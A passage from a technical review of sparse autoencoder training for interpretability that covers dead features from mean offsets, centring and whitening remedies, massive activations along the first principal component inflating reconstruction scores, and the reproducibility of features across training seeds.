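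### Tests on real activations

Simon and colleagues compared the ratio $\gamma$ with the share of dead features in untrained SAEs for 454 combinations of model and layer, using 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so the 454 cases are not fully independent. But in synthetic data, changing $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ or $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ alone moved the death rate along the same curve, which supports a causal role for $\gamma$.

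The formulas assume Gaussian signals, but in some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M, rare inputs produce unusually strong signals. In these layers, 5% to 15% fewer features were dead by ReLU than the formula predicts. In layer 29 of ESM3, a feature's largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, nearly twice the 4.3 expected of Gaussian data. A signal that strong can activate a feature even if its shift is very negative.

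They also normalise each token's activation vector before measuring $\gamma$. The vector's length doesn't change which features rank highest on that token, but a few long vectors inflate $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ and make the offset look small. Without this step, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death across the layers of DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61.

### Why training repairs the offset slowly

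The bias $\mathbf{b}$ could in principle learn the mean and remove the shift, but it often fails to. To find out why, Simon and colleagues tracked individual features on synthetic data with $\gamma=20$. Dead features with positive pre-activations that never ranked in the top $k$ mostly revived within about 200,000 steps, as the features above them shrank. Those with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as the bias moved, and none revived when they froze the bias.

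The bias moves toward the mean slowly when $\gamma$ is high. It came within 1% of the mean after about 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% of the distance at $\gamma=20$, and only 50% to 70% at 30 or more. This is partly because active features learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct. The bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps when all the features were frozen, but only 87% in 1 million steps when they were trained too.

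The absolute size of the mean also matters. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues train their SAEs with Adam, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move each coordinate of the bias by about 100. The length of AlphaFold3's mean is about 80,000, or about 4,000 per coordinate if spread evenly. Layer 9 of ESM3 has the same $\gamma$ of about 15, but the length of its mean is only about 500. Both SAEs started with about 98% of features dead. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

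### What auxiliary losses can and cannot do

The usual remedy for dead features is AuxK, an extra loss from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. If $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error, AuxK asks the highest-ranking dead features, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of it. The total loss becomes

$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2, \qquad \alpha\approx\tfrac{1}{32}$$

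AuxK gives dead features a gradient only if their pre-activations are positive, so features that the mean offset keeps below zero get none. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK doesn't make the bias learn faster either.

AuxK helps less directly, by preventing the loss of active features. When the features that reconstruct the mean start to shrink, they free places in the top $k$, but some other active features fall below zero. At $\gamma=20$, about one feature was lost this way for every two that revived. AuxK prevented nearly all of these losses up to $\gamma=20$ but not at $\gamma=30$, where most of the permanently negative features had been negative from the start.

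This account is compatible with the many cases where AuxK works well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 features on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, and AuxK cut dead features from 2,713 to 38 at $k=64$. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) normalised the activations first, and AuxK then eliminated the remaining 286 dead features without materially changing the reconstruction.

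### Mean-centring

Initializing the bias at $\mathbf{b}=\boldsymbol{\mu}$ removes the shift from every pre-activation. This adds no computation when the SAE runs, because the encoder subtracts the bias anyway. In untrained SAEs without AuxK, this initialization reduced the share of dead features from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

The benefit lasted through training. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one feature could identify reliably:

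| Features in the SAE | Concepts, not centred | Concepts, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size, so the revived features do useful work.

Centring can fail if a few extreme tokens, such as spike tokens, pull the mean away from the typical activation. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend centring on the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Extreme vectors influence it less than they influence the mean, which minimises the total squared distance. The table gives the share of dead features at the start of training, for the layer of each model where the choice mattered most.

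| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In the other 15 models, the mean and the geometric median nearly coincided.

Centring the activations leaves many features dead when almost all the variance lies in a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Only features aligned with those components can rank in the top $k$, so 73% of features were still dead after centring, down from 96%. Giving each coordinate the same variance reduced this to 49%, and whitening reduced it to zero.

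As a rule of thumb, Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. Their results fit this rule only loosely. All five layers that needed whitening were below 1.5%, but three other layers below 2% had almost no dead features after centring alone.

### Language models

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tested, so dead features are not inevitable in language-model SAEs. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low. The severe cases of dead features were in models of proteins, images and DNA.

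Even a language model can start with many dead features. In one layer of ModernBERT, 67.5% of features were dead before training, and centring brought this to zero. Larger models may start with more. The average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 that Holmström and colleagues measured correspond, by the earlier formula, to a $\gamma$ of about 2.5 to 10, and the TopK formula then predicts that 76% to 98% of features would start out dead. This estimate is rough because the variance in some of these models is concentrated in very few directions. Simon and colleagues didn't test models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, so their result doesn't show that training alone repairs the offset in those models.

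### Preprocessing in practice

Published SAEs differ in how they treat the offset and the scale of activations.

| Source | Starting value of $\mathbf{b}$ | Scaling | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Geometric median | Each token to length 1 | Kept |
| Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), *Gemma Scope* | Zero | One constant for all tokens | Start, end and padding tokens dropped |
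| McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2* | Zero | One constant for all tokens | Left out of the evaluation |

Only the starting value of the bias removes the offset immediately. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also subtract the average of each token's coordinates from that token, but this leaves the offset in place, as it does in LayerNorm. For example, tokens close to (20, 0, 0, 0) all end up close to (15, −5, −5, −5). *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same subtraction and a learned bias.

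Subtracting a learned bias centres the data only if the bias matches the mean. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes SAEs in which subtracting the decoder bias created an offset by giving weakly active neurons a constant non-zero input. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues instead adjust the encoder biases so that each feature initially activates at a target rate, which cancels each feature's shift separately.

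Dividing all activations by one constant leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, so it can't reduce the number of features that start out dead, but it can make the repair much faster. The two Gemma Scope projects scale activations to a mean squared length of 1, so the mean vector can't be longer than 1. At their learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$, Adam could move a coordinate of the bias from 0 to 1 in about 14,000 steps, and even the shortest Gemma Scope runs lasted about a million steps. This may be why Lieberum and colleagues could start their biases at zero.

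Simon and colleagues trained on unscaled activations, so some of the damage they found probably comes from scale rather than $\gamma$. When they normalised each token to length $\sqrt{d}$, the share of dead features on ESM3 fell to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer biological concepts than one trained without normalisation.

Scaling also affects how researchers reuse an SAE. Suppose training used $\mathbf{x}/c$ in place of the raw activation $\mathbf{x}$. Lieberum and colleagues show that the same SAE works on raw activations with unchanged weight matrices if the other parameters become

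$$\mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = c\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - c\,W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{b}' = c\,\mathbf{b}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\theta}' = c\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

Here the encoder no longer subtracts a bias, and $\mathbf{b}'$ appears only in the decoder. Another convention scales the average length to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 48 for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. A threshold of 0.001 under the unit-length convention corresponds to about 0.048 under this one, so thresholds and penalties from different projects aren't directly comparable.

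Dropping special tokens removes some extreme vectors but leaves any offset that the ordinary tokens share. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) combines a shared mean and scale for all its runs with an auxiliary loss, and reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

### Whitening before training

Whitening changes the shape of the cloud of activations as well as its position. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) whitens the activations, runs the SAE on the result, and reverses the whitening before measuring the error. The paper compares SAEs trained with and without this step on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages for the TopK SAEs over both models, two dictionary sizes and two values of $k$.

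| Measure | Standard | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 sparse probing accuracy | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preservation of next-token predictions | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Top-1 sparse probing tests how well a single feature predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. The gain of 5.5 points suggests that whitening helps individual features match recognisable concepts. But the unexplained variance rose by about a quarter, from 0.163 to 0.206.

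Two further tests measured whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept. Whitening did not significantly change the scores of TopK SAEs on either test. In ReLU SAEs, it raised the score on one test from 0.021 to 0.098, still below the 0.141 of standard TopK SAEs.

Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that whitening hurts reconstruction because it gives noisy directions the same importance as the rest. They reverse the whitening before computing the error, so this explanation can apply to the encoder's input but not to the loss. If an SAE instead computes its error on the whitened vectors, an error of one standard deviation adds the same amount to the loss in a low-variance direction as in a high-variance one.

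Whitening also subtracts the mean, and the comparison doesn't include centring alone. Some of the improvement in probing could therefore come from centring, though Simon and colleagues' results on Pythia suggest that it would contribute little.

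## Massive activations in sparse autoencoder training and evaluation

Centring can't remove the variance that a few spike tokens create along PC1. In Delisle and Tan's ten language models, PC1 holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance even after centring. They trained SAEs on these models and found that PC1 distorts two common ways of judging an SAE. It makes reconstructions look far more accurate than they are, and it fills the list of "most important" features with ones that a second training run doesn't reproduce.

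### Why GPT-2 has a small offset and a dominant PC1

Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens have a spike of size $M$ along a fixed direction, and the other tokens are near zero in that direction. The variance along it is $p(1-p)M^2$. If the ordinary variation in all other directions adds up to $R$, PC1's share of the variance is

$$w_1 \approx \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2+R}$$

In Delisle and Tan's sample, 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens have very long vectors, and PC1 accounts for 96.9% of the variance. By the formula, these vectors must be about 47 times as long as $\sqrt{R}$, the typical spread of ordinary tokens, for PC1 to account for that much.

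The same spikes move the mean by only $pM$ but contribute $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,M$ to the spread, so by themselves they can't raise the ratio $\gamma$ above $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.12 for GPT-2. A rare extreme value therefore produces a small $\gamma$ and a large $w_1$, while a constant offset like AlphaFold3's produces a large $\gamma$ and disappears when the mean is subtracted. The per-token scaling that Simon and colleagues apply before measuring $\gamma$ also hides the spikes. In one of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, 2,962 of 3,072 features fired regularly, so an SAE can have a severe PC1 problem even with few dead features.

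Training creates the dominant direction. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 21% after the second layer to 93% after the fourth, but it never exceeds about 5% in untrained copies of the model.

### A good score can hide a large error

The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, is an SAE's average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the error on one token. Its part along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so the squared lengths add up:

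$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}_{\text{PC1}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{e}_{\text{rest}}\|^2$$

Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where *content FVU* is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because it dominates the training loss. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

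$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, but its content FVU is $0.00037/0.00112 \approx 0.33$, so it fails to explain about a third of the variance outside PC1. A reconstruction that copied only each token's position along PC1 would explain 99.89% of the total variance.

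| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Total FVU can even rank models in the wrong order. Qwen's SAE has the lowest total FVU of these six and Gemma-2-9B's has the highest, but Qwen's has the largest content error. The SAEs still learn something useful. For comparison, choosing the best 64 principal components outside PC1 for each token leaves a content FVU of 0.36 in GPT-2 and 0.47 in Qwen.

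Calling the rest of the variance "content" implies that PC1 carries little content, and Delisle and Tan's tests mostly support this. Classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion were equally accurate with and without PC1 in their input, and classifiers given only PC1 were about as accurate as guessing. The models still depend on PC1, however. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. Using the average for the token's position instead restored the loss almost completely in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the loss was still 4.44. Qwen also has spike tokens at later positions, and a position average can't distinguish them from other tokens at the same position.

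### Rebuilding one direction from features that cancel

Let PC1 be the first axis, and take a spike token at (600, 0, 0). A single feature pointing along (1, 0, 0) with an activation of 600 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that each point only partly along PC1:

$$500\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 500\,(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0) = (600,\,0,\,0)$$

The parts outside PC1 are 400 and −400, so they cancel. A second training run could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead and get the same result, yet every feature in the first run has a cosine of only 0.36 with every feature in the second. TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so it doesn't favor either of these pairs over the other, and there are infinitely many more like them.

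Removing one feature from the first pair changes the reconstruction to (300, ±400, 0), which is wrong by 300 along PC1 and by 400 in a direction where the token had no component. Removing both features causes no error outside PC1. The damage from removing one feature is therefore weak evidence of what that feature represents.

Real SAEs do something similar with many more features. On spike tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features are partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan call these features *tiles*, and count a feature as a tile if its squared cosine with PC1 reaches a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model. Even a tile with a squared cosine of 0.04 has 96% of its squared length outside PC1, so much of what the tiles add outside PC1 has to cancel.

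A test for cancellation removed only the part of each important feature that lies outside PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 97% of the total damage in GPT-2, 92% in Qwen and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. For a broader group of PC1-aligned features in Qwen, the squared lengths of the parts outside PC1 added up to 457 times the squared length of their vector sum. For random groups of features, the ratio was about 1.

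### Important features that do not recur

Researchers often rank features by *ablation*, setting one feature at a time to zero and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked features in GPT-2 were less reproducible than features chosen at random. They trained up to five SAEs per model with different random seeds, and counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

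Seven of the ten models had this inversion, and in all seven PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. Layer depth also matters within a single model. In Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top 50 features recurred at a middle layer, where PC1 held 93% of the variance, while 96% recurred at the final layer, where PC1 held 11%.

Tiles explain most of the inversion. They are about 1% of active features and almost never recur, but they dominate the top of the ranking in the worst-affected models. The rare features with an alignment above 0.6 recur in every run, and features with almost no alignment recur at the normal rate.

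The results also depend on the type of ablation. Setting a feature to zero breaks the cancellation completely. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each non-zero activation with another non-zero value of the same feature, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 83%, with no change to the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, it reached only 27.5%. The two Gemma models show no inversion when features are ranked by ablation, but they do when features are ranked by gradients. With gradient ranking, only 16% of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 features recurred, compared with 58% of all features. PC1 is therefore a problem for more models than the ablation results suggest.

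In a larger study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Masking features that almost always reappear did far more damage than masking four times as many that almost never do. This is compatible with the result for tiles because tiles are such a small minority of features. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found that importance and reproducibility are weakly correlated (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19). In GPT-2, the inversion disappears by the top 150 features.

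Most seed instability is unrelated to PC1. Even after Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the training data, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together span roughly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. Different runs seem to learn different axes within that subspace, much as they learn different tiles for PC1.

### Why an L1 penalty helps

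In the example above, two tiles need activations that add up to 1,000, while a single aligned feature needs 600. In general, rebuilding a value $a$ along PC1 from features at an angle $\theta$ to it takes activations that sum to $|a|/\cos\theta$. An L1 penalty adds $\beta$ times the sum of the activations to the loss, so it penalizes tiling more than a single aligned feature.

Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 increased the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU hardly changed (0.1394 to 0.1387). SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty alone had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and the version of JumpReLU in this comparison, which don't penalize the size of activations, had the same inversion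 as TopK.

At $\beta=0.3$, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2's SAEs rose from 65 to about 1,307, so the penalty doesn't replace the tiles with one aligned feature, as the two-feature example suggests it would. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred. The penalty seems to give one set of features a lower loss than the alternatives, so that different runs end up with the same set. The parts of the features outside PC1 also came to agree, with their average cosine rising from 0.17 to 0.83, so the shared PC1 direction alone can't account for the improvement.

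Initializing one feature of a TopK SAE along PC1 also reduces tiling. In GPT-2, the typical number of tiles fell from 65 to 1 and the share of the top 50 that recurred rose to 68%, but content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, possibly because the number of active features fell from 2,864 to 2,106.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is *PC1 bypass*. It removes each token's component along PC1, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the reconstruction:

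$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathrm{SAE}\big(\mathbf{x}' - (\mathbf{v}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{v}_1\big) + (\mathbf{v}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{v}_1, \qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

The language model still receives the spikes it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to represent them. For an existing SAE, one can instead leave features with an alignment of at least 0.01 out of the importance ranking. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. The table shows the percentage of features that recur in another run.

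| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Exclusion makes rankings about as reproducible as bypass does and needs no retraining, but it can't improve the reconstruction because it leaves the SAE unchanged. Bypass lowered content FVU by 34% in Qwen, from 0.330 to 0.218, but by only 1% to 5% in the other models.

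Part of this gain comes from the extra number that bypass stores for each token. With 63 features plus the PC1 value, bypass kept 99% of its improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan also measured how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Bypass reduced this increase by 44% in Qwen and 8% in GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure comes from one seed, and the benefit vanished in a separate comparison over three seeds. The evidence that bypass produces a better SAE therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

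That second comparison also covered other preprocessing methods. "Normalised" means subtracting the mean of each token's activation vector from its coordinates, then scaling the vector to a fixed length. "Norm-filtered" means leaving tokens out of training if their activation vectors are more than ten times the median length. Loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

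| Method | GPT-2, content FVU | GPT-2, loss | Qwen, content FVU | Qwen, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Bypass, 63 features + PC1 | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitened | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Normalised | 0.138 | 4.129 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Norm-filtered | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |

Whitening reduces content error as much as bypass does, and Saraswatula and Klindt found that it also improves probing. But it gives PC1 no more weight than any other direction, so errors along PC1 grow. In Qwen, whitening raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard SAE's value. Choosing between the two SAEs by total variance explained would therefore select the standard one, even though its content error is larger.

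An SAE trained with norm filtering performs very badly on the high-norm tokens excluded from its training, so it is usable only if those tokens also bypass it at inference. On ordinary tokens alone, filtering slightly improved content FVU in GPT-2 (0.136 to 0.134) but worsened it in Qwen (0.278 to 0.343).

Dropping the first token is simpler, but it works only if all the massive activations occur at that token. The table gives the first principal component's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens.

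| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Llama's BOS token seems to confine massive activations to the first position. Without it, later tokens also produce them, and excluding the first position no longer helps. In GPT-2, excluding the first position from the importance ranking raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining the SAE.

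### What the remedies do not improve

Bypass makes features more reproducible but not consistently more useful. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features at a time for four text-classification tasks, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

They also had one language model describe each of the top 100 features and a second model use the description to predict where the feature fires. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen writing the descriptions, bypass raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's tiles fire almost exclusively on the BOS token, so they are probably easy to describe even though they aren't informative. For randomly chosen features, the scores barely changed in GPT-2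 (0.75 to 0.76) or Pythia-1.4B (0.77 to 0.76). Bypass therefore seems to improve the ranking of features more than the features themselves.

An editing test also gave mixed results. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and changed their activations to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding PC1-aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, and bypass raised it to 7%, 38% and 2%. Under every method, the rate was zero for Pythia-160M and about 65% for Gemma-2-2B.

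### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also compared total and content FVU in SAEs released by other groups. The median ratio between the two was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope.

Preprocessing accounts for much of this. For one of OpenAI's SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled activations it was trained on and 10.9 on the original ones. By the formula for content FVU, PC1's share is about 3% in the first case and 91% in the second. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extremely long activations from training but did not state the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8% of activations from the evaluation, the ratio in early and middle layers fell from 92–220 to about 1.03. Qwen Scope's huge ratios therefore come from tokens that its SAEs never trained on, and are little evidence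 of the SAEs' quality on ordinary text.

Individual SAEs can also have a higher ratio of content FVU to total FVU even when the median is low. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, for example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a content FVU of 0.28 and a total FVU of 0.18. The ratio also depends on text length, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, it was 8.1 on separate texts of 128 tokens and 1.5 on continuous stretches of 2,049. Two evaluations of the same SAE can therefore give very different total FVUs (here 0.024 and 0.119) while its content FVU barely changes (0.194 and 0.178).

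### Vision models and paired activations

Spikes in vision transformers have a similar effect. In DINOv2-base, PC1 accounts for 96.2% of the variance across image patches. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. Bypass lowered the content FVU only to 0.333, and the share of all features that recurred across seeds fell from 29% to 17%. The gain in reproducibility may not extend to vision models, though Delisle and Tan didn't report how often the most important features recurred there.

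Registers reduced PC1's share of the variance to 4% and nearly closed the gap between total and content FVU, so total FVU better reflects how well the autoencoder reconstructs content. But they did not make the activations easier to reconstruct. The model with built-in registers had a content FVU of 0.441, higher than without them.

Delisle and Tan also tested *crosscoders*, SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations from one list of features. Researchers use them to compare layers or training stages. In four comparisons within Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds. Bypassing PC1 in both sets raised this to between 83% and 93%, while bypassing a random direction had no effect.

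### Are dense features artefacts?

Some SAE features fire on a large share of tokens, even though SAEs are meant to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature *dense* if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They asked whether such features come from SAE training or from the language model, mainly using Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

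The main test was to train an SAE on layer 25, remove the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and train a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect. Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations. The test doesn't show that they carry content, since a direction can vary on every token without giving later layers any information about the text.

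Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so representing a quantity that takes both signs requires two features. One such pair consistently reconstructed most of PC1, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove it or add many more like it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not interpret this pair, but they found roles for some others, such as tracking a token's position in a sentence. Another pair affects how certain the model's predictions are. Its effect shrank when they held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed, so it seems to work by rescaling the rest of the vector, as Qiu and colleagues propose for outlier dimensions.

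Delisle and Tan's results suggest treating the aligned pair and the tiles differently. Features that point almost exactly along PC1 recur in every run, so they are not artefacts, even if they carry little content. Gemma-2-2B is the only model where Delisle and Tan found two such features. A different seed produces different tiles, which makes the tiles artefacts for the purpose of interpretation.

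However, PC1 may not be the same direction in the two studies. When Delisle and Tan left out special tokens, as Gemma Scope's developers do in training, PC1's share in Gemma-2-2B fell from 77% to 15%. The remaining PC1 therefore need not come from massive activations. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.
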